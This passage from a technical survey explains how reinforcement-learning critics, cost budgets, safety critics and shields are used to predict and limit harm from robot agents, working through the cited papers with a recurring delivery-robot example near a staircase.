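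Lan and colleagues read the value of the action the agent was about to take, which can reveal an imminent failure that the state value misses. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) examines an agent in a grid world where stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. Just before a fatal step, the Q-value of that step was −0.007, but the state value was 0.760. The paper defines the state value as the value of the best available action, and the agent could still have stepped away.

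Some monitors measure the gap between the critic's values for the best and worst actions, which is large when a mistake would have serious consequences. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that such measures can miss dangerous states and flag harmless ones, and that they don't indicate how often either error occurs.

### Critics on working robots

In *Asking for Help* (2023), an early robot system, the robot stopped and asked for a person if the learned state value stayed below a threshold for more than a set number of frames. The designers tuned the threshold and the frame limit on human-labelled runs so that the system met their requirements for missed failures and false alarms.

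In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) describe a more recent system at Chef Robotics, where a two-armed robot assembles sandwiches. The robot's policy learned by imitation and had no critic, so they trained one separately. The critic takes the last eight seconds of images and joint positions and outputs a smooth value that tracks progress and a sharper estimate of whether something is going wrong now. In one run, a disturbance made the robot skip the lettuce. The failure estimate rose to 1.00 and triggered an alert, while the smooth value barely moved.

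This follows from the training targets. In a successful run, the target for the smooth value climbs from about 0.23 to 1. In a failed run, it follows the same curve until the stage that goes wrong, then shrinks by 1% per frame, at two frames a second. Two seconds after the failure begins, the target has fallen by only 4%, and after ten seconds by 18%. Frames before the failure have the same targets as frames in a successful run, so the smooth output has little chance of warning of a failure that hasn't started. For the same reason, it isn't a value function in the strict sense, which would average over the successes and failures that can follow.

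Sa and colleagues improved the failure output by adding records of when human operators had taken over the robot, which raised its AUROC on 24 held-out episodes from 0.69 to 0.94. It flagged 95% of mistakes before the operator reacted, up from 35%, with a median lead of 2.4 seconds. The threshold allowed false positives on 5% of frames, or about seven frames in the 73 seconds a typical sandwich takes, though an alert counted only if it lasted for consecutive frames. Sa and colleagues say that the predictions lag the true failure by several seconds, so an alert that comes before the operator reacts may still come after the mistake. All their results are from one task on one station, and they did not compare the output with an outside detector.

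An alarm based on the mean value can also fail to distinguish a slow run from a risky one. In the step-counting value function of Amin and colleagues, each remaining step counts as −1 and a failed episode as a large negative number, say −1,000. A robot that is certain to finish in 190 steps then has a value of −190. So does a robot with a 90% chance of finishing in 100 steps and a 10% chance of failing, since 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −190.

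Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested learned value estimates on recorded runs of two real robot arms. On Franka arm tasks that were not in the training set, a network trained by bootstrapping had an AUROC of 0.68 and a Brier score of 0.215, against 0.57 and 0.288 for the same network trained directly on the final outcomes. Half of the Franka runs were failures, so a constant forecast of 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25. The bootstrapped estimates were therefore modestly informative, but the directly trained network's estimates were worse than that constant forecast. On a WidowX arm, the bootstrapped network had an AUROC of 0.71, while an existing detector whose scores aren't probabilities reached 0.83.

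Critics have also failed to predict a slower kind of breakdown, in which a robot policy collapses during training. *ANCHOR* (2026) studies policies that learn first from recorded data and then from their own practice. Neither the volatility of the critic's updates nor changes in which actions it rated highly consistently tracked these collapses. One of these measures fell short even though it compared each critic with the final critic from the same run, which isn't available until training ends. The paper doesn't rule out that unstable critics contribute to the collapses.

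### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

Vasudev and colleagues found that interventions on language-model agents can ruin successful runs as well as rescue failing ones. *RESCUE* measures both effects for robots. It runs two vision-language-action models in simulation, saves the complete state every few steps, and restarts from the saved states to find out what each intervention would have achieved. None of the monitors it tests is a reinforcement-learning critic, but the same measurements apply to any alarm.

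How much an alarm helps depends largely on what it triggers. *RESCUE* counts a state as recoverable if the estimated chance of success from there is at least 50%. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 runs passed through a saved state that was recoverable by simply carrying on. A scripted manoeuvre raised that number to 34. In it, the robot pauses, may release what it is holding, pulls back and tries again. With a deliberately weakened policy, the same manoeuvre cut the number from 50 of 51 to 43.

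The other possible response is to stop and start again, but a false alarm then adds much more to the total penalty than a correct alarm saves. *RESCUE* assigns a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to the running time of a typical successful attempt. In the condition with those 66 failures, 13.7% of attempts fail. Stopping a doomed attempt at its first step saves about 0.23, while a false alarm adds about 1.24 because it requires a reset and a fresh attempt. Over 1,000 attempts, a detector that stopped all 137 failures at the first step would save about 31, and 25 false alarms, or 2.9% of the 863 successes, would cancel that saving. Across both models, *RESCUE* reports that such a detector breaks even at a false-alarm rate between 2.0% and 3.3%.

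Real monitors catch fewer failures, and later. One monitor counts the time since the robot's hand last moved more than a centimetre. It detected 88% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220, which saves about 11 per 1,000 attempts. But it also interrupted 7.25% of the successes, which loses about 78, so the robot would have done better with no monitor.

*RESCUE* applied five conventional measures of detection and timing to each of 15 pairings of a monitor with a test set. Of the 75 results, 61 favoured the monitors, but in none of the 15 pairings did stopping on the alarm reliably cost less than never intervening. Some of the high detection scores were an artefact of episode length. Every failure ran until the time limit, while successes ended early, so counting elapsed steps alone gave a perfect AUROC of 1. Sending the robot into the recovery manoeuvre instead of resetting it cut the cost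 of alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but they were still not clearly worthwhile on the two stronger policies. A monitor reduced costs in some tests of a weakened policy, which failed more often.

These figures depend on how much harm a failure does. All the failures in *RESCUE* were timeouts in a simulator, so they wasted time but caused no damage. If each failure also did damage equivalent to five resets, and an immediate stop prevented that damage, the same calculation would raise the acceptable false-alarm rate from 2.9% to about 41%. A delivery robot near a staircase is closer to that case, and its overseer could reasonably accept many unnecessary stops, provided that the alarm comes before the robot falls.

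## Cost critics and limits on expected harm

An alarm can help only after a run has started. An overseer can limit harm earlier by giving the agent a cost budget while it is still learning.

### Maximising reward within a budget

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an ordinary decision problem with a second number at every step. The environment responds to each action with a reward and also with a cost, such as 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π over a whole episode, and J_C(π) its expected total cost. The agent's task is to

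maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the cost budget. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define a cost value Vᶜ(s) and a cost advantage Aᶜ(s, a) to go with the expected cost Qᶜ(s, a).

A budget lets the overseer state how much harm is acceptable, and the algorithm finds the penalty that keeps harm to that level. The alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty for harm from the reward, but the right size of penalty is hard to guess. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred costs outside a narrower safe region. The robot incurred very high costs with a penalty weight of 1, and with a weight of 5 it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

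The overseer sets the cost function and the budget. Training then gives the overseer the cost critic's forecast of harm from a given state and the penalty the algorithm settles on, which shows how much reward the agent gives up to stay within the budget.

Discounting can make a budget allow a higher chance of failure than its value suggests. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) points out that if entering a failure state costs 1 and everything else costs 0, J_C is essentially the discounted probability of failure. With γ = 0.99, a crash after 100 steps adds only 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37 to the total, so a budget of 0.04 would allow an 11% chance of such a crash.

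### Finding the price of a fall

Suppose the overseer of the delivery robot sets a budget of d = 0.04, or four falls in a hundred deliveries. If the robot takes the short route on a share x of its deliveries, then

J = 10x + 7(1 − x) = 7 + 3x

J_C = 0.10x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.01 + 0.09x

The budget requires 0.01 + 0.09x ≤ 0.04, so x can be at most 1/3. The best policy within the budget takes the short route on one third of runs and has an expected reward of 8.

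A learning algorithm doesn't know these formulas and has to find the policy by trial and error. The Lagrangian method, a standard technique for constrained optimisation, combines the reward and the constraint in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ (lambda) is never negative. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step. The short route is then worth 10 − 0.10λ and the long route 7 − 0.01λ. The two are equal when λ = 3/0.09, or about 33.3.

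The right λ is the one that makes the best achievable L as small as possible. For the robot, the best achievable L is

g(λ) = max(10 − 0.06λ, 7 + 0.03λ)

No policy within the budget can earn more than g(λ), because staying under the budget only adds to L. The lowest point of g is therefore the tightest such ceiling. It lies at λ = 33.3, where both expressions equal 8, exactly the reward of the best policy. The slope of g at any λ is d − J_C for the policy that is best at that λ, so moving downhill gives the update

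λ ← max(0, λ + η[J_C(π) − d])

The penalty rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 100, and the robot always takes whichever route is worth more at the current λ. It takes the short route at first, so each update adds 100 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 6. After six updates λ is 36, the robot switches to the long route, and λ drops by 3 to 33. At 33 the short route is worth slightly more again, so the robot takes it and λ rises to 39. From then on λ cycles through 39, 36 and 33, and the robot takes the short route in one round out of three. Its average cost per round over each cycle is 0.04.

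The average hides two problems. If an engineer stops training when λ is 33 and deploys that round's policy, the robot will take the short route every time and fall on 10% of deliveries. A smaller η would keep λ closer to 33.3 but take longer to bring it there. With η = 1, λ stays within 0.1 of 33.3 once it arrives, but the robot goes past the stairs on every run for the first 556 updates. Practical algorithms change the policy gradually instead of switching between routes, but they have the same problem with delay.

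The example also shows why no fixed penalty can replace the budget. The robot always prefers the short route if the penalty is below 33.3 and the long route if it is above. At exactly 33.3 it is indifferent, and only the budget determines how often it takes each route. A single constraint is therefore enough to require a randomised policy here, although Kushwaha and colleagues attribute the need for such policies to the presence of several constraints.

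Once λ settles, it measures how much reward the agent would gain per unit of extra budget. For the robot, allowing one more fall per hundred deliveries would add 33.3 reward over those deliveries. If λ settles at 0, the budget isn't limiting the agent. The budget may be impossible to meet if λ keeps rising. With a budget of d = 0.005, for example, even a robot that always took the long route would exceed it, and λ would grow without limit.

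The cost critic and the multiplier also depend on different evidence. In common versions of the method, the critic determines which actions training discourages, while λ responds to the average cost of recorded episodes. If the critic underestimates the danger of the stairs, the policy will use them more often, but the falls will still raise λ. This provides a useful check on a biased critic, but only after harm has occurred, and λ can't make the critic distinguish a dangerous route from a safe one.

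Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, measured how well such methods stay within a cost limit. They compared 12 algorithms on nine simulated tasks, in which the agents had to observe speed limits or avoid unsafe areas, with a cost limit of 25. The standard combination of PPO with a learned multiplier ended above the cost limit on four tasks. On three of them it was over by less than 2, but on the fourth, a swimming robot reached an average cost of 30.5.

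Their own algorithm adds a correction to λ while the policy exceeds the cost limit. The correction grows with the size of the excess and is smaller where small changes to the policy have a large effect on cost, to avoid overshooting. The algorithm's final cost was below 25 on all nine tasks, though this sometimes reduced its reward. On a simulated cheetah, its reward was 2,008, while another method reached 2,871 and also kept to the limit. Belouadah and colleagues warn that the correction relies on accurate estimates of how changes to the policy affect cost, which are harder to get when costs are rare.

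### Constrained policy optimisation

Waiting for λ to catch up means accepting violations during training. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced, instead tries to keep every intermediate policy within the budget. It predicts the cost of a new policy π from data gathered with the current policy πₖ, and searches only among policies that meet two conditions:

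J_C(πₖ) + E[Aᶜ(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d

D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

The expectation in the first condition covers the states that the current policy visits and the actions that the new policy would take there. The condition adds this expected change in cost to the current cost. In the second condition, D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and δ is a small limit called the trust region. The prediction needs this limit because it does not account for the new states that the new policy will visit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that such approximations match the true value and slope at the current policy, so they are reliable only close to it.

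One update goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy, record its rewards and costs, and estimate the reward and cost advantages of its actions.
2. Replace the reward and cost predictions by straight-line approximations and the divergence by a quadratic one, which makes the problem quick to solve.
3. Calculate the multipliers for this update from scratch, and use them to propose new policy weights.
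4. Shorten the proposed step until the estimated conditions hold. If no policy in the trust region meets the budget, take a step that only reduces cost.

Suppose the delivery robot's current policy takes the short route on 10% of runs. Its expected cost is 0.019, so the short route has a cost advantage of 0.10 − 0.019 = 0.081 and the long route has a cost advantage of 0.01 − 0.019 = −0.009. There is only one decision, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) drops out. If a new policy takes the short route on a share x of runs, its predicted cost is 0.019 + 0.081x − 0.009(1 − x), which simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09x. CPO can therefore raise x towards 1/3 over several updates and stop there. Unlike the Lagrangian robot, this one doesn't have to exceed its budget to learn how heavily to penalize a fall.

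In longer tasks the prediction is only approximate. Achiam and colleagues prove that, if each update solves the problem exactly, the next policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. This is a weak guarantee for long tasks. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is 1,400ε. A new policy whose actions cost 0.1 more than the old policy's in a single state could be 140 over budget without breaking the bound. The bound also assumes the true cost advantages, and a learned critic supplies only estimates.

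CPO did much better than its worst case in experiments on simulated robots that had to stay inside a region or collect apples without touching bombs. The experiments compared it with a learned multiplier, using the same trust region for both. CPO brought costs almost directly to the limit on every task, while the learned multiplier often overshot or undershot. On the circle task, the four-legged robot with the learned multiplier stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at about the 350th update. Its costs then spiked because the multiplier couldn't rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the limit but could substantially reduce its reward.

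In most of these tests, Achiam and colleagues gave CPO an extra safety margin by adding to the cost a learned prediction of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. Without that margin, CPO narrowly failed to satisfy the true constraint.

A later paper, *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), argues that CPO's approximations often produce policies that exceed the budget, which then need recovery steps and waste data. In Belouadah and colleagues' comparison, CPO ended with an average cost of 33.3 on one car-navigation task and 28.1 on a one-legged robot, both above the limit of 25. An overseer should take "constrained" to describe what the algorithm is designed to achieve, and measure the finished policy's costs separately.

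### Turning one budget into limits at each state

The Lagrangian method and CPO both compare a total with a single limit, which gives little indication of how much harm is acceptable partway through an episode. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) give each state its own allowance L(s) in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with L(start) no larger than the limit d. At each state, the expected immediate cost plus the expected allowance at the next state must not exceed the current allowance. If a state has an allowance of 5 and the next action costs 1, the allowance at the next state must average 4 or less. A policy that obeys this rule at every state can't have an expected total cost above d.

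The method needs a starting policy already known to be within the budget. That policy's cost values are valid allowances, and the algorithm can spread any unused budget over them. For the delivery robot, always taking the long route uses 0.01 and leaves 0.03 to distribute. In theory, every later policy stays within the budget, but the allowances are guaranteed to allow the best policy only if the starting policy is close enough to it.

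*Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) does not require knowing how far the starting policy is from the best one. An ordinary cost critic estimates the future cost from a state, while a backward value function estimates the average cost that the policy has already incurred by the time it reaches that state. The algorithm keeps the sum of the two below the budget d at every state. Its guarantee holds only if the policy changes slowly, and the final policy may earn less than the best one within the budget. In a grid world whose budget allowed an agent to cross at most two pits, the method kept to the limit better than the Lyapunov approach but earned somewhat less reward.

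A backward value is still an average over the ways of reaching a state. *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) instead adds the cost recorded so far in the current episode to the cost critic's prediction of future cost, and multiplies the reward by a weight that depends on this sum. With a budget of 25 and the paper's example settings, the weight is almost 1 when the sum is 20, 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25 and −2 at 26. An agent that has already used 20 of its budget therefore loses reward for actions that would have been acceptable at the start of the episode.

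Their critic is less suitable for an overseer to use as a measure of risk. Its training penalizes large estimates to avoid overestimating future risk. If the penalty's weight were 0.1, for example, the best-fitting estimate for a true cost of 0.10 would be 0.10/1.1 = 0.091, and bootstrapping would repeat the shrinkage at every step. The forecasts would be systematically too low, especially for harm far in the future.

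### What a limit on the average permits

With a budget of 0.04, the delivery robot may take a 10% risk on a third of its runs, because the CMDP limits the average risk and not the risk of a single delivery. The average also covers different starting situations. If the robot serves three offices equally often, it could meet the budget by always taking the short route to one office and the long route to the other two. People on the stairs to the first office would then face the 10% risk on every delivery there.

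*TRC* (2023) calls CPO's problem "expectation-constrained". *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) discusses that kind of constraint alongside several stricter ones. A worst-case constraint requires the total cost to stay below a limit in every episode. A chance constraint restricts the probability of exceeding the limit. A conditional value at risk (CVaR) constraint restricts the average cost over the worst episodes, such as the worst 1%. Jiang and colleagues use a related measure, the expected excess over the limit, which gives more weight to episodes that end far above the limit than to those that end just above it.

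The constraints can rank the same policies differently. Suppose one policy has a 4% chance of causing damage of 1, and another has a 0.04% chance of causing damage of 100:

| Measure | 4% chance of damage 1 | 0.04% chance of damage 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Chance of any damage | 4% | 0.04% |
| Largest possible damage | 1 | 100 |
| Average over the worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 4 |
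| Expected excess over a limit of 1 | 0 | 0.0396 |

The two policies are equal under a limit on expected cost, but a limit on the chance of damage favours the one that can cause a disaster. Only the last three measures reflect how bad that disaster would be.

None of these automatically solves the delivery robot's problem. The robot falls at most once per delivery, so its chance of a fall equals its expected cost, and a chance constraint of 4% permits the same mixture of routes. A worst-case constraint of no falls rules out both routes, since even the long one has a 1% risk. To forbid the 10% risk whenever it arises, the overseer has to limit the expected cost of each action.

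For some hazards, the limit must hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues cite the force in a robot's joints, the dose in a medical treatment and the pressure in a chemical plant, where exceeding the limit once can be catastrophic. They note that engineers often enforce such limits with a mechanism outside the learned policy.

Jiang and colleagues handle several kinds of constraint by including the cost so far in the agent's state and penalising only the episodes that exceed the limit. Their small example has a cost limit of 4 and three paths, two with a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and one with a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The agent must take each of the two higher-cost paths at least 10% of the time. An ordinary Lagrangian penalty has to reach 2.6 before the agent's average cost is within the limit, while theirs has to reach only 1.1 because it does not penalise the lower-cost path.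 With either penalty, the agent then takes the higher-cost paths as rarely as it can and earns an average reward of 4. Taking them half the time would earn 5.5 and still meet an average cost limit of 4.

Their method provably solves a problem with a tail constraint when it penalizes only the excess. But the penalty determines how strict that constraint is, and the strictness isn't known in advance. An overseer who wants a particular limit on bad outcomes still has to adjust the penalty and measure the result.

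### Learning the cost from feedback

All these methods assume that someone can write down the cost function. Doing so is feasible for falls but much harder for risky overtaking or aggressive lane changes. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) assumes that the overseer knows the cost budget but can recognise unsafe behaviour only when they see it.

Between rounds of training, the algorithm cuts recorded episodes into segments, and an evaluator marks a segment as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The algorithm then copies each segment's label to every step inside it and trains a classifier on the steps. This labels every unsafe step correctly but mislabels safe steps that share a segment with an unsafe one. If a safe step also appears in enough safe segments, the classifier can learn that it is harmless. Steps that are more likely unsafe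 than safe according to the classifier receive a cost of 1, and the rest receive 0. The agent then trains on these costs with PPO and a learned multiplier.

The classifier is meant to err on the side of caution. If the delivery robot crosses the lobby on every trip, and more than half of the labelled trips include a fall, the classifier will treat the lobby as unsafe even if the falls happened elsewhere. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with an ideal classifier and feedback covering every state, the learned cost is never below the true cost, so a policy that meets the budget on learned costs also meets it on true costs. This guarantee doesn't extend to a neural network that has to extrapolate to unfamiliar states. Excess caution also reduces reward. On one task, Chirra and colleagues recovered some of the lost reward by loosening the budget, but an overseer who loosens it too far loses the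 guarantee.

To save the evaluator's time, the algorithm shows them only episodes that contain enough states unlike those already labelled. In a comparison, this method needed about 1,950 queries on average and worked better than choosing episodes at random or by the classifier's uncertainty, each of which had a budget of 2,000.

Chirra and colleagues tested the method on 11 simulated control tasks and three driving scenarios. They report that it reached about 80% of the performance of the best run with known costs on 7 of the 11 tasks. When a simple robot had to reach goals among obstacles with a cost limit of 40, the method earned a reward of 24.7 at a cost of 35.1, compared with 26.2 at a cost of 34.2 for the best run with known costs. It did worse when the robot had to push an object, earning half as much or less. In the driving scenarios, its violation rate was comparable to that of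 an agent trained on the true costs.

A learned cost function can also be used to train a different agent. Chirra and colleagues used the costs learned with the simple robot on the goal task to train a four-legged robot, leaving out information about the robot's own body. The four-legged robot had an average cost of 37.3, within the limit of 40, and earned a reward of 1.20, compared with 1.45 when trained with the true costs.

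On the goal, pushing and driving tasks, the evaluator had to label every step. The obstacles in the goal and pushing tasks were too small for coarser labels, and an untrained agent was so unsafe in the driving scenarios that every longer segment would have been marked unsafe. The evaluator was a script with access to the true costs. Human evaluators would sometimes miss a hazard or label it inconsistently, and a missed hazard would make the learned cost too low, the error that the method's guarantee excludes.

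## Safety critics and shields that block actions

A cost budget limits the average harm a policy causes. An overseer who wants to rule out particular dangerous actions needs an estimate of each action's risk and a rule for blocking those that are too risky.

### A threshold on each action

A safety critic estimates the probability that the agent will eventually fail if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. It is a cost critic whose cost is 1 when the agent fails, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The overseer sets a threshold, and the agent may not take any action whose estimated risk is above it.

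A threshold of 0.05 blocks the delivery robot from ever taking the short route, so it earns a reward of 7 per delivery. A cost budget of 0.05 would let it take that route on four deliveries in nine and earn 8.33 on average. The robot earns less under the threshold, but the limit holds on every delivery.

Errors in the critic have an equally abrupt effect. If the short route's true risk is 0.10 but the critic estimates it at 0.05, the robot may take that route every time. An estimate of 0.06 is almost as inaccurate, but it blocks the route. A critic's average error is therefore of little use in predicting how well a threshold will work. Some methods train conservative safety critics, which are deliberately biased towards overestimating risk.

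### Learning the risk where failure is tolerable

A safety critic has to learn from the kind of failures it is supposed to prevent. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) first let the agent fail where failure does little damage, such as in a simulator, and then use the critic to limit exploration on a new task. They assume that nobody can specify in advance which actions are dangerous, but that failures are easy to recognise once they happen, such as a robot falling over or dropping an object.

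Let I(s) be 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. The critic learns by bootstrapping towards

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ_safe · E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action the policy takes there. Discounting can weaken a threshold just as it weakens a cost budget. With γ_safe = 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen 30 steps later has an estimate of 0.9³⁰ = 0.04, which passes a threshold of 0.05.

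During pre-training, the agent explores widely with soft actor-critic to expose the critic to many kinds of failure. But training the critic on all this experience would make it overestimate risk. Suppose the delivery robot begins by moving at random, and often walks onto the landing and falls down the stairs. The critic would learn that stepping onto the landing is dangerous, even though a careful robot could turn back there. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic only on episodes in which it already restricts the policy's actions. In those episodes, a cautious step usually leads to more cautious steps, so its estimated risk stays low.

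On the new task, the critic filters the agent's actions and constrains updates to its policy. The published fine-tuning algorithm doesn't update the critic further, so any mistakes from pre-training would carry over. Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, a four-legged walking robot and a five-fingered hand. They report substantially fewer falls and dropped objects than with standard methods and earlier methods designed for safety, and faster, more stable learning.

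### Recovery policies and reachability

Filtering works only if some acceptable action remains. When the estimated risk is too high, Recovery RL and similar methods hand control to a second policy meant to get the agent out of danger. Srinivasan and colleagues describe an earlier robot system with a "reset policy" that returned the robot to its starting conditions whenever a value function dropped below a threshold. They argue that their own method filters out risky actions early enough to make a reset policy unnecessary.

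A recovery policy can also limit the damage from an unavoidable failure. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, cite SafeFall, which predicts when a robot is about to fall and switches to a policy for falling safely. They object that such systems need extra controllers and switching rules, and usually don't train the safety mechanism jointly with the main policy.

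The right moment to switch depends on what the recovery policy can do. A robot that can brake within half a metre may go closer to the stairs than one that needs two metres. The risk under the robot's usual policy doesn't show this. A reachability estimate does, because it measures the lowest probability of failure that any later behaviour could achieve:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min risk(s′, a′)

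The sum is over the possible next states, the minimum is over the actions available there, and the risk is 1 in a failure state. Suppose the delivery robot rolls one step closer to the stairs. If it then follows its usual policy, it has a 10% chance of falling, so a safety critic for that policy outputs 0.10. If it brakes at the next step, the chance is 1%, so the reachability estimate is 0.01. The lower estimate gives the robot more freedom, but it matches the robot's real risk only if something makes the robot brake in time.

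Reachability estimates also allow small risks to add up. Suppose the robot takes ten steps along the landing, each with an immediate 4% chance of a fall, and could turn back safely after any of them. The estimate is 0.04 at every step, so a threshold of 0.05 allows all ten. The total chance of a fall is 1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%. An accurate safety critic for the robot's actual policy would output 0.34 at the first step, which is above the threshold, so that step would be blocked.

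### Shields computed from a model

A shield checks each action an agent might take and blocks or replaces those it classifies as unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two kinds. A pre-shield removes every action whose risk is above a set threshold before the agent chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice, for example with braking or with the safe action that has the highest Q-value. If every action exceeds the threshold, the paper's pre-shield allows only the least risky ones, so a threshold of 0.05 doesn't always keep the risk below 0.05.

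The TempestPy software computes reachability risks once, before training, without a critic. It uses a model that lists the states, the actions and the probability of every outcome. In one test, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 allowed only a few falls into the lava during training. An unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in.

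The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. If the model wrongly gives the short route a risk of 0.05, the shield will allow the route and the robot will fall at twice the guaranteed maximum rate. Models are also hard to build, and TempestPy can currently handle only small numbers of states.

When the probabilities are unknown, engineers can estimate them from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with a confidence interval and computes the shield for the worst case within the intervals. The paper's shield tracks a running budget for the probability of a violation, but a simple threshold of 0.05 is enough to show the effect of the intervals.

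Suppose the delivery robot has tried each route 100 times and fallen 5 times on the short route and once on the long route. A shield based on the point estimate of 0.05 would allow the short route, although a robot with a true risk of 0.10 has about a 6% chance of falling 5 times or fewer in 100 trips. A robust shield, which uses the upper end of the 95% interval, would block the short route because its interval runs from 0.016 to 0.113. It would also block the long route, where the upper end is 0.054. After 1,000 trips with 10 falls on the long route, the upper end would drop to 0.018 and the robust shield would allow that route.

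Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found the same trade-off in a media-streaming problem, a gridworld and a version of Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With too few samples, they sometimes couldn't construct a robust shield. The robust shields they could construct met the required probability of safety. Rewards with these shields were low at first and rose as the intervals narrowed. Shields based on point estimates often gave higher rewards but frequently missed the safety requirement when data was limited. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the tests could have missed small shortfalls in safety. The formal guarantee doesn't depend on these tests, but it holds only with the chosen confidence level, which was 95% in the experiments.

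The method takes its samples from a simulator. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the agent gathers the data as it learns, and the algorithm recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. Early on, a cautious shield blocks untried actions as readily as actions known to be dangerous, which keeps the agent from collecting the data that would show which untried actions are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random, so the shield can't guarantee safety during training.

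They also show that safety and reward both depend heavily on how far ahead the shield looks. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier one with more reward, then follows it for 100 steps. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, 40.1% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, and with a horizon of 100 or more, none were. The longer horizon also reduced the reward from 9.57 to 5.12. In another environment, where an agent collects rewards near a gravity well, lengthening the horizon from 6 steps to 200 reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

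### ProSh: a shield that relies on a learned critic

A shield doesn't need a model if a learned critic estimates the risk. Srinivasan and colleagues' filter works this way, but it applies a fixed threshold. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) introduced ProSh, which uses a cost budget and tracks how much remains.

Its backup critic, Q_b(s, a), estimates the lowest expected future cost that any behaviour could achieve after action a. This is a reachability estimate for cost instead of for the probability of failure. Each episode runs as follows:

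1. The remaining budget x starts at the cost budget d, or slightly below it as a safety margin.
2. The actor receives the state and x. It proposes a probability for each action, along with an allowance, which is the expected cost the agent may still incur if it takes that action.
3. The shield raises any allowance that is below the backup critic's estimate for the action, because no later behaviour could keep the cost that low.
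4. The shield averages the allowances using the proposed probabilities. If the average is within x, the proposal stands. Otherwise, the shield moves just enough probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost to bring the average down to x. If even that action's estimated cost exceeds x, the agent takes it with certainty.
5. The agent draws an action and carries it out. The new x is that action's allowance, minus the backup critic's estimate for the action, plus its estimate of the lowest cost achievable from the next state.

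If the critic is accurate, the last step deducts, on average, the cost just incurred. The next state gets a larger budget if it is more dangerous than expected and a smaller one if it is less dangerous.

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 0.04 and its actor proposes to take the short route every time. Ignoring discounting, the shield raises the allowance for that route to 0.10, which is over budget. The share of probability it has to move to the long route is

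λ = (0.10 − 0.04)/(0.10 − 0.01) = 2/3

The robot then takes the short route on one third of its deliveries, which is the best policy within the budget. A shield that blocks any action with a cost above 0.04 would rule out that policy.

If the backup critic outputs 0.05 for the short route, the same calculation gives λ = 0.01/0.04 = 1/4. The robot takes the short route three times out of four, and its true expected cost is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0775, almost twice the budget. The shield can't correct the critic's error, but it still limits the use of the short route, whereas a threshold of 0.05 would allow that route every time.

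The safety theorem makes this dependence explicit. Let Δ be the largest error of the backup critic over all states and actions. If the starting budget x₀ is large enough to be achievable according to the critic, the expected discounted cost is at most

x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

The bound's form fits the budget update in the fifth step. Each update uses two estimates that can each be wrong by Δ, and an error of 2Δ at every step adds up to 2Δ/(1 − γ) after discounting. The paper gives slightly different constants elsewhere, but the excess is always proportional to Δ.

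With γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is 200Δ. Keeping it below 0.01 would require the critic's error to stay below 0.00005 in every state. The robot's error of 0.05 would permit an excess of 10, which guarantees nothing when a fall counts as 1. An overseer usually can't measure Δ either, because tests reveal the error only in the states they cover. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list conditions under which Δ shrinks to zero, such as Q-learning with a table and enough exploration, but these offer little reassurance early in training.

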